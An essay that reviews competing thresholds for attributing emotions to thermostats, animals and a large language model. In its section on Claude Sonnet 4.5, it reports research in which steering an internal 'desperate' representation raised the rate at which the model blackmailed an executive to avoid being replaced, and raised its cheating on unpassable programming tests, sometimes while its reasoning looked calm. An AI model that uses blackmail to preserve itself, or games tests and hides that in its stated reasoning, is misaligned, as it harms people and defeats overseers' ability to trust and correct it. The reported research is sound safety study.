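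One possible reply is that most computer interrupts last a tiny fraction of a second and leave the computer's priorities unchanged, while an emotion replaces one set of goals with another. This criterion excludes keystrokes but not a low battery, which makes many laptops dim the screen, slow the processor, postpone updates and finally save everything and shut down. A single crude signal changes many processes until someone plugs the laptop in. This is a better example of a system-wide mode than anything the delivery robot did.

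The laptop lacks a plan, which for Oatley and Johnson-Laird is a sequence of steps that links the present situation to a goal. In their account, an emotion usually begins when a plan's prospects change. The operating system doesn't represent the essay that someone is trying to finish, so it can't detect that the essay is now unlikely to be finished. This distinction is based on how a system works, so it doesn't rule out all machines. A delivery robot that plans its route, detects that it will be late and changes mode has everything the laptop lacks.

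Borotschnig's list excludes the laptop too, mostly because an ordinary operating system doesn't store episodes with a record of how good or bad they were. A programmer could add this feature, and the laptop might then learn that the battery tends to fail during long video calls in a particular café, and start saving power on arrival. If it also chose general policies first and judged the results, it would seem to meet every condition on the list.

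### Animals with few goals

Oatley and Johnson-Laird use the same threshold to exclude insects, arguing that in insects, as in the AI programs of their day, a simple cue triggers a fixed action. They say that an insect or a car-assembly robot in an environment it isn't suited to will fail disastrously or repeat itself, whereas a mammal will become emotional and may find another option. Later experiments make this view of invertebrates look too harsh, but they don't undermine the threshold itself. The shaken bumblebees did more than give a fixed response to a cue. So did the shocked crayfish, whose escape apparatus Oatley and Johnson-Laird give as an example of a specialized processor.

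The worm *C. elegans* is simpler. Shocked worms ignored food. If they did so because fleeing took priority over feeding, the worm has two goals, one body and a way for one goal to interrupt the other, so it passes Simon's test, though it probably fails the test of plans.

A frightened animal may have nothing to interrupt. For example, a well-fed rat may be resting in its cage when it hears a tone that has come before shocks. According to Simon, a system that is doing nothing when a new goal arises just starts on that goal. If emotion required an actual interruption, the resting rat would be a weaker candidate for fear than a rat that was eating, although both freeze. It is more sensible to require only that the system be able to have competing goals, whether or not they compete at the time.

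An animal could in principle absorb food from the water around it, never mate and have only predators to deal with. It would detect them, flee, stay alert for several minutes and learn which places to avoid. Nothing would compete with its safety, so it would have no emotions under a threshold that requires competing goals, although it might do well on persistence, scalability and learning. Whether that is correct depends on whether fear exists to settle conflicts between goals or to respond to danger. Most animals that people study have to do both, so observing them does little to show which is right.

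Sloman has long complained that people use "emotion" for too many different states, and Simon had already called it a label for "a mixed bag of phenomena". Sloman's later work sorts emotions by the machinery they need. Being startled requires only fast reactions, apprehension requires the ability to consider what might happen next, and obsessive grief or jealousy requires a system that tries to direct its own attention and fails. A worm could be startled without being capable of the other two kinds of emotion, and a planning program with no body might be capable only of apprehension.

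## Emotion representations in a large language model

A large language model learns from text in which people describe their emotions and act on them, so it has far more information about human emotions than a worm or a delivery robot does. It writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text and repeating. Its developers first train it to predict tokens in an enormous amount of mostly human writing. Representing emotions helps it do this, because a furious customer and a contented one write different emails. The developers then train it to write the replies of one character, an AI assistant.

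In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that the model has "functional emotions". They work for Anthropic, which makes the model.

### How to find an emotion in a list of numbers

As the model processes a token, its layers build up a long list of numbers called an activation. To find out how emotions affect this list, the team chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which comes to about 205,000 stories. The stories could not use the emotion word or a direct synonym, so fear had to show in what a character did, thought or faced. The team then fed the stories back into the model and calculated a vector for each emotion:

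emotion vector = average activation in that emotion's stories − average activation across all the emotions

If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 3) in stories about fear and (4, 1) overall, the vector for fear would be the difference, (1, 2). A passage with an activation of (6, 5) would then equal the overall average plus twice the fear vector. The team also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a related precaution of keeping emotion words out of all the input texts and guiding the model to express different emotions.

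Similar emotions had similar vectors. The main difference among the vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81), and the second with their ratings of arousal (r = 0.66). The team doesn't find this surprising, since the emotion words alone might produce a similar pattern. Evidence of when the vectors become active and what they do is more informative.

### From a painkiller to a missing contract

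The vectors respond to what a text means. When a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the number in the sentence to a dangerous dose makes the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another test, a cheerful user reports that 8,000 milligrams have cured the pain and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector still becomes active, so it must reflect the situation rather than the user's mood.

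Very different situations can also activate the same vector. "Desperate" became active when an executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, when the model's code kept failing its tests, and when the model noted in a long programming session that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. "Surprised" became active when a user asked about an attached contract but had attached nothing. These situations have little in common except their significance, whereas the heater responds to every cause of cold only because they all change one temperature.

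### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it runs, much as experimenters use light to activate neurons in a mouse. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5 per cent as long as an average activation.

The team first asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering the model with "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if two activities started with equal scores and one was then shifted by this much, the model would choose the shifted one about 77 per cent of the time after "blissful" steering and about 15 per cent of the time after "hostile" steering.

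In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The team also used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so the model had to admit failure or cheat. The table gives results for one version of the blackmail scenario and one programming task, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

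| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished version too often recognized the scenario as a test. Across seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it.

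Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but stronger steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. A more intense state therefore produced a different kind of behaviour, as when a prey animal stops freezing and flees, although very strong steering may also just disrupt the model's planning. Steering towards "desperate" could make the model cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Steering away from "calm" produced as much cheating on the task in the table, but with outbursts in capital letters. Cheating and emotional language can therefore change separately, which is a reason to count them as two effects.

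### What the team claims

Sofroniew and colleagues define "functional emotions" as behaviour like that of a person under the influence of an emotion, arising from internal representations of emotion concepts. This is narrower than a bare functional definition, since a frightened fly does not behave like a person, but also broader, because it does not require anything to matter to the system. The team does not claim that the model feels anything. It also points out that the same method could find vectors for hunger and physical soreness, so a vector for fear is not in itself a sign that the model is afraid.

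Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as "locally scoped", meaning that they mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. A person who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the vectors track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return to tracking Claude's own afterwards.

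The team looked for a lasting state by training a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. The classifier was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, against about 7 per cent by chance. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The team concludes that a lasting state, if there is one, either takes a form this method can't detect or exists only as information the model can look up when needed.

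Context does have some lasting influence. In one test, a user says that the marriage has been going really well or has been really hard, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. The "happy" vector stays more active throughout the description when the marriage is going well. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong requirement for such a model, because it can look back at earlier text, whereas a brain must sustain some activity to preserve a state.

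### Does rereading count as persistence?

A heater could similarly keep a log of past temperatures and recalculate its total error every minute, instead of storing a running total. After a cold spell, it would produce exactly as much heat as the ordinary heater. A functional definition gives no reason to say that only the ordinary heater's state persists, so rereading can count as persistence.

A harder problem is that the stimulus may still be present. The shadow leaves the fly's arena, but a message about an eviction notice stays in the conversation, and the model can use it when generating every new token. If the model still writes anxiously an hour later, it may be responding to the message itself. An experimenter could test this by deleting the message and keeping the replies that followed it. If the model's next reply still differed from that of a model that never saw the message, the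 message's effect would have persisted through the model's own earlier replies.

Steering could show whether an emotional state lasts inside the model or is carried by the words it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model throughout the blackmail test, so their results don't show how long the effect would have lasted afterwards. An experimenter could steer towards "desperate" for the first half of a programming task and then stop. The model stores some results of its earlier processing for later use, and these would still contain traces of the steering. If the model cheated more than usual only while it could use these stored results, the state would have lasted inside the model. If it also cheated more after recalculating them from the text alone, the text would have carried the state.

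Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, proposes a related test in which experimenters sustain a disturbance, remove it and watch the system recover. Zare warns that recovery alone shows nothing, because any system drifts back when the disturbance stops. The test therefore needs a control system that behaves the same way in ordinary use but acquired that behaviour differently, for instance, from a prompt instead of training.

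### Can a fixed network reorganize itself?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that a system with emotions must interpret situations according to context and then reorganize its processing in response. It doesn't need a body or conscious feeling. A frightened person, for example, attends to the threat, decides faster and prepares to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. They think Claude partly meets the interpretation requirement, but object that having one consistent vector per emotion doesn't fit well with how much emotions vary in the human brain. Averaging weakens this objection, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories and would look consistent even if the individual cases varied a lot.

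They think the evidence falls well short of showing reorganization. The network runs the same sequence of calculations for every token, and an emotion vector influences the output just as any other feature of the context does. They are right that evidence of interpretation is not evidence of reorganization, but a fixed sequence of calculations can still change what the network attends to. When a person becomes frightened, much of what changes is also the activity in existing connections.

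In this type of network, attention gives every available token a score s and turns the scores into shares:

share = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all available tokens)

The rule never changes, but the scores depend on the activations, which steering alters. Suppose two words, one about a threat and one about the weather, have equal scores and each receive half of the attention. If an active "afraid" vector raises the first word's score by 2, its share rises to 88 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a change like this would narrow attention without changing the network's structure.

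Goldenberg and Gross say that attention does not narrow in this way, but they report no measurement of it. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines three studies, including Sofroniew's, and finds that none tested for biases in attention, memory or judgement. It would be more accurate to say that nobody in this dispute has shown whether attention changes.

Decision speed can also be measured by how many tokens a model writes before it decides, since every token requires the same sequence of calculations. Williams describes an experiment by Han and others on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to find its way through a maze. They found an axis in its activations that distinguished success from failure. Steering towards failure made the model keep interrupting its reasoning on maths problems, lowered its confidence in its answers and made it refuse more requests. The first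 two effects are changes in how the model works through a problem, so they are some evidence of reorganization, though in a different model.

The evidence on motivation is mixed. In another experiment that Williams describes, Ren and others gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models used it more in conversations that they tended to rate as making them less happy, but the connection was much stronger in some models than in others. The models may have learned that certain topics are inappropriate, which would explain both the low ratings and the early endings. Gilg and others found a vector that controlled which task Gemma-3-27B chose, but steering had no such effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the vector also left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it can be only part of what produces those choices.

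The judgement bias test used on bees could help settle the matter. Within a conversation, an experimenter could teach the model to choose door A for a large reward when it sees a low number, and door B for a small reward when it sees a high one. The experimenter would then steer the model with the "afraid" vector and present intermediate numbers. The doors need neutral labels because the "afraid" vector directly makes words such as "panic" more likely. If steering shifted the model's criterion for choosing a door without causing more random errors, that would be the same kind of evidence that researchers accept from bumblebees.

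### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other speaker. The model uses the same vectors for the user, itself and characters in a story, so neither set is specific to the assistant.

Williams argues that the vectors may therefore be closer to beliefs about emotions than to emotions. Someone can think that a friend is upset without being upset, and an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. Anthropic instead compares the model to a method actor whose understanding of a character affects his own behaviour.

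A model may have emotions of its own even if it uses the same machinery to represent other characters' emotions. Mice that watch a fight use many of the same neurons as mice that fight, but nobody concludes that a fighting mouse is only representing aggression. Williams also allows that a separate mechanism might mark some emotions as the model's own. The comparison with acting is limited too, because an actor who plays a desperate man doesn't commit the character's crimes, whereas a model that plays a desperate assistant sends the blackmail email. Even if the model is only playing a role, its representation of the character's desperation has the effects that a functional definition requires.

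*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, takes a more favourable view of what such states could do. On this view, a system that can recognize when its approach is failing and change its strategy will cope better with new situations than one that treats every situation alike. But the paper also describes a sceptical reading, on which the vectors are evidence of what language models have imitated, not of consciousness.

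### The model beside the heater

The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the heater that has proportional and integral control.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Yes | Yes |
| Valence | Probably | Doubtful |
| Persistence | Doubtful | Yes |
| Generalization: different stimuli cause the same state | Yes | Yes, trivially |
| Generalization: the state carries over to other contexts | Yes under steering, otherwise unclear | No |
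| Global modulation | Partly | No |
| Synchronization | Doubtful | No |
| Goal competition | Yes, within the scenarios | No |
| Learning | Not shown | No |
| Conscious awareness | Unknown | No sign of it |

Valence is only probable because the preference results support it but the blackmail results don't. Steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both reduced blackmail, and Williams notes that the team never steered along the pleasantness axis itself.

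Steering the model with a vector extracted from stories about desperate people also makes it cheat at programming, which is far broader generalization than any crayfish experiment has shown. But this is only qualified evidence of carry-over, because the team induced the state by steering. A closer equivalent of moving a shocked crayfish to a maze would be a distressing conversation followed by an unrelated programming task, without steering.

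The model meets the goal competition threshold because it has to choose between staying in operation and behaving decently, or between passing the tests and being honest, and the "desperate" representation changes which goal it chooses. Its synchronization is doubtful because "desperate" can lead it to cheat without any sign of desperation in what it writes, though people hide their emotions too. On learning, the state doesn't change the model's weights during a conversation, and Williams finds no evidence that Han's success signal updates what a model values.

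### Described batteries and real ones

A boiler with frost protection has another advantage over Claude as a candidate for having emotions, because the boiler is damaged if its control fails. Nothing comparable obviously happens to Claude when a conversation goes badly.

Zare makes such stakes the first of three conditions for emotional character, which means stable emotional dispositions, such as courage, that one can judge as good or bad. The conditions are:

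- **Regulatory embodiment.** Some internal variables must affect whether the system can keep working, and changes in them must reorganize its attention and action.
- **Temporal continuity.** Past episodes must change how the system evaluates things, beyond supplying text for it to look up.
- **An integrated self-model.** The system must connect its stakes and history to its own capacities and commitments.

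Zare requires none of these three conditions for functional emotion and says current language models have a "limited but genuine" form of it. Critics therefore can't cite the conditions as reasons to deny that Claude has functional emotions. Borotschnig's criteria are stricter, since they require needs and stored emotional episodes even for emotion-like control.

A functionalist might object to the first condition by saying that a written report of a low battery could do the same job as a low battery. Zare answers that a model can ignore the report, or a later sentence can contradict it, but a dead battery stops the system regardless. The variable must limit what the system can do next, and a text-based system could in principle have such variables. The same reasoning should apply to memory. An assistant that reads notes about its past fails the second condition if the past makes no difference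 unless someone inserts the notes, but not just because the notes are text.

Zare suggests testing for stakes by checking whether an agent plans differently when its budget of computing time or tool calls is really depleted than when the depletion is only described. Claude's "desperate" vector became active at a sentence about its token budget, and a false sentence might well have had the same effect. But a thermostat with a string around its coil also responds to a false reading, so responding to one false warning doesn't show that nothing is at stake. A better test would give an agent many warnings, some of them false, and see whether it learns to plan by the number of tool calls it actually has left rather than by the warnings.

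## Are the thresholds principled or gerrymandered?

Finding a condition that a thermostat fails is easy, but a good threshold must also classify everything else sensibly. The table compares nine thresholds across eleven cases. "Generalization" here means only that a state carries over to another context. It doesn't include reaching the same state from different causes, because even a thermostat can do that. "Disputed" includes cases where the evidence is indirect or missing, but a device that shows no sign of awareness fails the awareness threshold.

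| Case | Scalability | Valence | Persistence | Generalization | Global modulation | Synchronization | Goal competition | Learning | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | Fails | Disputed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Heater with integral control | Passes | Disputed | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Delivery robot with three goals | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
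| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Passes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Worm after a shock | Disputed | Disputed | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Fly after shadows or air puffs | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Crayfish after shocks | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
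| Bee after shaking or sugar | Disputed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Mouse after air puffs | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Rat after a tone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
| Person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed | Passes | Passes | Passes |

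Generalization comes closest to separating animals from appliances. Flies, crayfish, bees, rats and people pass, while the thermostat, the heater and the delivery robot fail. But a building with a stored alarm level would also pass, so the division looks clear partly because of which devices the table includes.

### Four tests of a threshold

Someone may have chosen a threshold because it produces a verdict that looks right, so the verdict alone doesn't make the threshold principled. Four tests help to distinguish principled thresholds from gerrymandered ones.

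1. The threshold has a reason other than its verdict on thermostats.
2. Meeting it predicts other properties of emotion, as knowing that an animal is a mammal predicts that it has hair.
3. Its defenders would accept a device that met it. If they would respond by adding another condition, this one was not what mattered to them.
4. Its verdicts hold for cases that nobody had in mind when proposing it.

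| Threshold | Independent reason | Predicts other properties | Device accepted | Holds for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Yes | Sometimes persistence | No | No |
| Valence | Yes | What an animal learns to seek or avoid | Doubtful | No |
| Persistence | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
| Generalization | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| Global modulation | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
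| Synchronization | Yes | Weakly | Doubtful | Partly |
| Goal competition | Yes | Interruptions, changes of priority | By some | Partly |
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Needs plus memory | Yes | Untested | Yes, as "emotion-like" | Partly |
| Preferred activation | Weak | Untested | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Conscious awareness | Yes | Not by itself | Yes | Impossible to check |

Almost every threshold has a reason independent of excluding simple feedback control. Scherer wanted synchronization to separate emotions from moods and attitudes, Simon wanted to explain how a mind with limited capacity meets urgent needs, and awareness matters to anyone who cares about suffering. Approach and avoidance help any animal that can move. In *Animal emotion*, Paul and Mendl (2018) add that animals benefit from running faster from greater threats, and that persistence is especially useful when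 threats come in clusters.

Suppose a predator appears in 2 per cent of minutes on average, but in 20 per cent of the minutes just after an attack. If an animal loses 1 unit for each minute it keeps watch and 20 units when it is surprised, watching is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5 per cent. The animal should therefore stay alert after an attack and relax later. If attacks came at random, the risk after an attack would still be 2 per cent, and staying alert would be a waste.

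This is a good reason for an animal to have a persistent state, but not a reason to call that state an emotion. A thermostat could also benefit from a persistent state, because cold minutes come in clusters when someone leaves a window open. To justify a threshold, a theorist has to explain why the word "emotion" should begin to apply there, not just show that the property is useful.

The conditions that mention biology, such as Slime Mold Time Mold's restriction to biological control systems, do worst on the first test. The requirement of a genetically determined level of activation also excludes every machine, because machines have no genes.

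On the second test, generalization and global modulation do better than persistence. If shocks in one tank change a crayfish's choices in another, several processes may be using the same state, which is a reason to check whether the shocks also change its feeding. Persistence alone gives less reason to check. Synchronization predicts rather little in people, whose facial expressions and feelings often agree only loosely. Awareness doesn't distinguish emotions from other states, since hunger and pain are also conscious.

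The emotion primitives do badly on the third test, because nobody who proposed scalability or persistence concluded that a heater with integral control has, to a small degree, the same kind of state as a frightened fly. Petersen, by contrast, accepts machines that learn from mismatches between their beliefs and desires, and Borotschnig accepts that programs meeting his list have emotion-like control. Most people would presumably accept that a device was afraid if it really felt fear, though nobody knows how to check whether it does.

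Sleepiness is a useful case for the fourth test, since people rarely have it in mind when they propose thresholds for emotion. It comes in degrees and is unpleasant to resist. It outlasts the late night that caused it, continues when a person moves from the office to the car, and impairs attention, memory and judgement. It therefore has all four primitives and global modulation, yet few people would call it an emotion. Adolphs could exclude it for the reason he excludes hunger, that it isn't about anything in the environment. That distinction is sensible, but it adds a condition beyond the primitives and global modulation.

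Other thresholds have trouble with cases described earlier. The animal that has only predators to worry about is a problem for the threshold that requires goal competition, and the person who keeps no trace of the past is a problem for those that require learning or stored episodes.

### Do the four primitives go together?

The second test is partly empirical. If the four primitives belong to one kind of state, they should tend to rise and fall together. In *Examining affective structure in chickens* (2018), Paul, Edgar and colleagues tried to measure all four in laying hens with a single apparatus.

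The apparatus had a red side and a yellow side, each with one plain and one striped chamber. The team assigned 12 hens to each of four mildly unpleasant stimuli: puffs of air, a fine spray of water, a moving toy snake and recorded alarm calls. Each hen experienced her stimulus in one chamber, such as the red striped one, and spent an equal time undisturbed in the matching chamber on the other side. On three later days, she could walk freely around the apparatus for ten minutes.

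Avoiding the chamber where the stimulus had occurred counted as negative valence, and the size of the change counted as intensity. Continued avoidance on later days counted as persistence. Avoiding the neighbouring chamber, which had the same colour but a different pattern, counted as generalization.

Air puffs reduced the time hens spent in the chamber by a median of 19 percentage points on the first day and 18 on the second, but the effect was no longer significant on the third. The spray reduced it by 20, 18 and 21 points. The two stimuli were about equally unpleasant by this measure, but avoidance seemed to last longer after the spray. Yet avoidance generalized significantly to the neighbouring chamber only in hens that had received air puffs, and only on the third day.

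Paul and colleagues conclude that intensity and persistence may not always match. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Finding a significant effect for one stimulus but not another doesn't show that their effects differ, especially with only 11 or 12 birds in each group. The hens also had another training session with the stimulus shortly before every test, so the study measured how long learned avoidance lasts with daily reminders. A hen could avoid a chamber for three days while feeling calm.

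Generalization also has a different meaning here. A hen that avoids a plain red chamber after an unpleasant time in a striped red one has generalized from one place to a similar one. In the shocked crayfish, a state persisted into a task unrelated to shocks. Researchers could find either kind of generalization without the other, so those who use the same four words may not be testing the same four properties.

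The toy snake and the alarm calls had no significant effect on where the hens went. They may have been too mild, or hens may not readily connect them with coloured walls. Paul and colleagues also suggest that a sign of danger might make a hen withdraw at once without giving her anything to learn from. If so, valence is two properties, an immediate tendency to approach or withdraw and a value the animal can use in learning. The bacterium has the immediate tendency, but nothing in the chemotaxis experiments suggests it has the second property.

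### Three definitions and three sets of animals

Paul and Mendl explain why theorists often disagree about which animals have emotions. A descriptive definition records how people use a word. Paul and Mendl's descriptive definition of "emotion" centres on conscious experience, and they think it is too human-centred for research on animals. A prescriptive definition specifies what a particular theory is about. They compare three of these, and a different set of animals counts as having emotions under each.

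The primitives of Anderson and Adolphs give the largest set, which includes fruit flies and perhaps roundworms. In *What Are Emotional States, and What Are Their Functions?*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions more narrowly, as states produced by rewards and punishers. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid.

The narrowest threshold comes from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who connect emotion with goal-directed learning, in which an animal knows which reward an action brings. In one experiment that Paul and Mendl describe, rats got one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats cut back most on the action that had produced that food, so they must have learned which food each action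 produced.

Balleine then trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never tasted before, and later made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten that food while hungry, and so had experienced how good it was in that state. Dickinson and Balleine propose that emotion, which they think is conscious in such cases, carries this information from the older systems that react to food to the newer system that plans how to get it.

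By 2018, nobody had repeated these revaluation experiments in any animal except the rat. Paul and Mendl expect that many other mammals and birds would pass, but the tests are demanding. They think none of the three definitions is superior, and they compare emotional processes to the layers of an onion.

The onion comparison fits the evolution of human emotion, but a machine can have some layers without others. A program that learns which button earns points would meet a version of Rolls's definition that allowed machines, even if its reward signal didn't persist. The heater has persistence but doesn't learn. The comparison also doesn't help someone decide how many layers are enough.

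### Rolls's boundary

Rolls's reason for his definition has nothing to do with appliances. In *Precis of Emotion and Decision-Making Explained* (2014), he argues that it is simpler for genes to specify goals than to specify the actions that achieve them. He also says in the abstract of *What are Emotional States, and Why Do We Have Them?* (2013) that an animal can then learn any action that reaches the goal. To take illustrative numbers, specifying an action for each of 10 goals in each of 50 situations would take 500 genetic instructions, whereas specifying only the goals would take 10, plus a general ability to learn.

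Rolls's boundary depends on whether an animal can learn an arbitrary action, meaning one that evolution has not already linked to the reward. According to Paul and Mendl, Rolls excludes a single-celled organism that swims towards food along a chemical gradient, because its swimming is a built-in response. A bacterium's graded response and chemical memory do not change its classification.

Arbitrary learning is hard to demonstrate. Pigeons peck at a light that signals food as if they had learned to work for it, but they keep pecking even when each peck cancels the food. Four-day-old chicks mostly failed to learn to walk away from food in order to get it. A better method is to train opposite actions for the same reward, because no built-in tendency would favour both. Guinea pigs learned to turn their heads left or right when a buzzer sounded, and could switch when the experimenter reversed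 the rule.

By this standard, the evidence for many animals is thin. The crayfish that learned to walk to the safe end of a tank when a light came on were already facing that way, so they may only have learned when to use an existing response. Paul and Mendl report that nobody has systematically catalogued which species can learn arbitrary actions. Their later review, *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, uses a similar definition, which they expect to cover many invertebrates. But it calls the states "affective states" to distinguish them from "emotion" in the everyday human sense.

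Rolls's boundary passes the first two tests well. It has an independent reason, and knowing that something is a punisher predicts what an animal will avoid, what it will give up and which new actions it will learn. The third test is harder. A program could store one value V for turning left and another for turning right, usually choose the higher, and update the chosen one after each attempt:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

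Here r is 1 if the program receives a reward and 0 if it doesn't. Ten rewards in a row raise V from 0 to 0.65. If the experimenter then starts rewarding the other direction, the program eventually switches, as the guinea pigs did. The program is hardly more complicated than the heater. Rolls's wording mentions animals, but his reason also applies to machines, because engineers can save effort by specifying goals and letting a machine learn the actions.

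New cases also cause difficulties for Rolls's threshold. It implies that each crisp someone eats from a packet produces an emotion, because each is a reward. It also implies that an animal that fled from predators, hid for an hour and ate nothing would have no emotions if it could learn only built-in responses. The philosopher Katz (2000), in *Emotion, representation, and consciousness*, objects that reinforcement and causation are not enough to define emotion. *Reinforcement and punishment* (2000) raises the narrower worry that Rolls relied almost entirely on experiments with monkeys and other non-human primates and may have overlooked evidence about the nature of instrumental learning.

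### Chauvinism and liberalism

The learning program illustrates a general problem for functionalists. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that don't have them. He imagines the citizens of a large nation following simple rules, signalling to one another by radio, and together reproducing the functional organization of a human mind. Functionalism seems to imply that the nation has mental states of its own, which Block finds very hard to believe.

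A functionalist can avoid this by requiring a closer match to human psychology, but the theory then risks chauvinism, denying mental states to things that have them. Martians who behaved much as people do, but whose minds worked differently inside, would not meet the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a main attraction of functionalism was that it seemed less chauvinistic than theories that identify mental states with states of a human-like brain.

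A threshold for emotion with few conditions would count a laptop low on battery as having an emotion, while one with many may exclude an octopus. Adolphs and Andler say that some features on their list probably arise from how nervous systems can carry out a computation. Such features would be poor requirements for a machine. For example, if brains need lasting activity because they can't reread the past, it would be chauvinistic to demand it from a language model, which can reread earlier text.

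A threshold could avoid both errors in Block's dilemma, attributing emotions to systems that lack them and denying emotions to systems that have them. But to recognize such a threshold, a theorist would already have to know which systems have emotions, which is what the threshold was supposed to determine.

### The circle in the method

Adolphs and Andler drew their list from accepted examples of emotion, so it would not be surprising if flies scored better on it than heaters.

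Barrett makes a similar point about experiments in *Functionalism cannot save the classical view of emotion*. A scientist who shocks a rat and measures its freezing learns about fear only if the scientist has already decided that shocks cause fear and fear causes freezing. She concludes that researchers stipulate definitions of emotion rather than discover them. Worse, in her view, they can go on believing in a hidden central state whatever the evidence.

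This kind of circularity need not be a problem. People originally judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of warmth, and later used them to correct that sense. For example, a cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Adolphs and Andler similarly expect science to revise a first list supplied by everyday psychology.

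Adolphs and Andler have, to some extent, used the list to correct the examples it came from. They are willing to conclude that the awe people feel when listening to music isn't an emotion, and Adolphs now excludes moods. But these revisions all remove human states. A stricter procedure would include near misses from the start, such as sleepiness, hunger and the heater with integral control, and keep only features that separated them from fear and anger. It could also compile the list from some emotions and test it on others.

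Barrett is only partly right that central states are unfalsifiable. If the crayfish's avoidance of light, blood glucose and feeding each turned out to have a separate cause, that would be evidence against a single state. But no experiment of that kind could show that a central state deserves the name "emotion", so she is right about the definition.

### Three defences

Scientists may refine a vague word to suit their work, and a threshold introduced for convenience can still mark a real difference. Barrett mentions astronomers' decision to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet. They were discovering similar bodies and wanted to avoid an ever-growing list of planets, so they were partly seeking this result. But their criterion, that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, separates eight bodies from the rest by a wide margin. A threshold for emotion could also mark a real difference,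 even if people chose it partly for the result it gives.

No such margin has appeared for emotion, and different thresholds suit different purposes. Someone studying how brains store signals may use persistence as the threshold, while someone writing animal welfare rules may use feelings. In his comment on Adolphs and Andler, Scarantino recommends several theories, for example one of intense, brief emotions found in many species and another of milder, longer ones that depend on language. This would make each threshold much easier to justify, but whether a fly has emotions would then depend on which theory was used.

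Another defence treats emotion as a cluster of properties that occur together for a causal reason. Birds typically have feathers, wings, beaks and light bones because they share an ancestry, and an ostrich is still a bird although it can't fly. Similarly, a state might lack one or two features of the cluster and still be an emotion. The defence requires a common cause for the features. A central state that many processes use would be a good candidate, because it would explain why carry-over and global modulation often occur together.

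But scalability and persistence can both come from a single integrator, as in the heater, so we learn little from finding them together. Anderson and Adolphs think the primitives probably evolved separately, for various purposes, and that brains later combined them. If so, the primitives cluster because of how animals evolved. Engineers could build machines with any combination of the primitives, and for many of those machines there might be no fact about whether they had emotions.

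The simplest defence is that no condition has to be sufficient on its own. A newborn girl is unmarried but not a bachelor, and that is no objection to defining a bachelor as an unmarried man. Likewise, the heater's persistence counts only against the claim that persistence is sufficient for emotion, which Anderson and Adolphs don't make.

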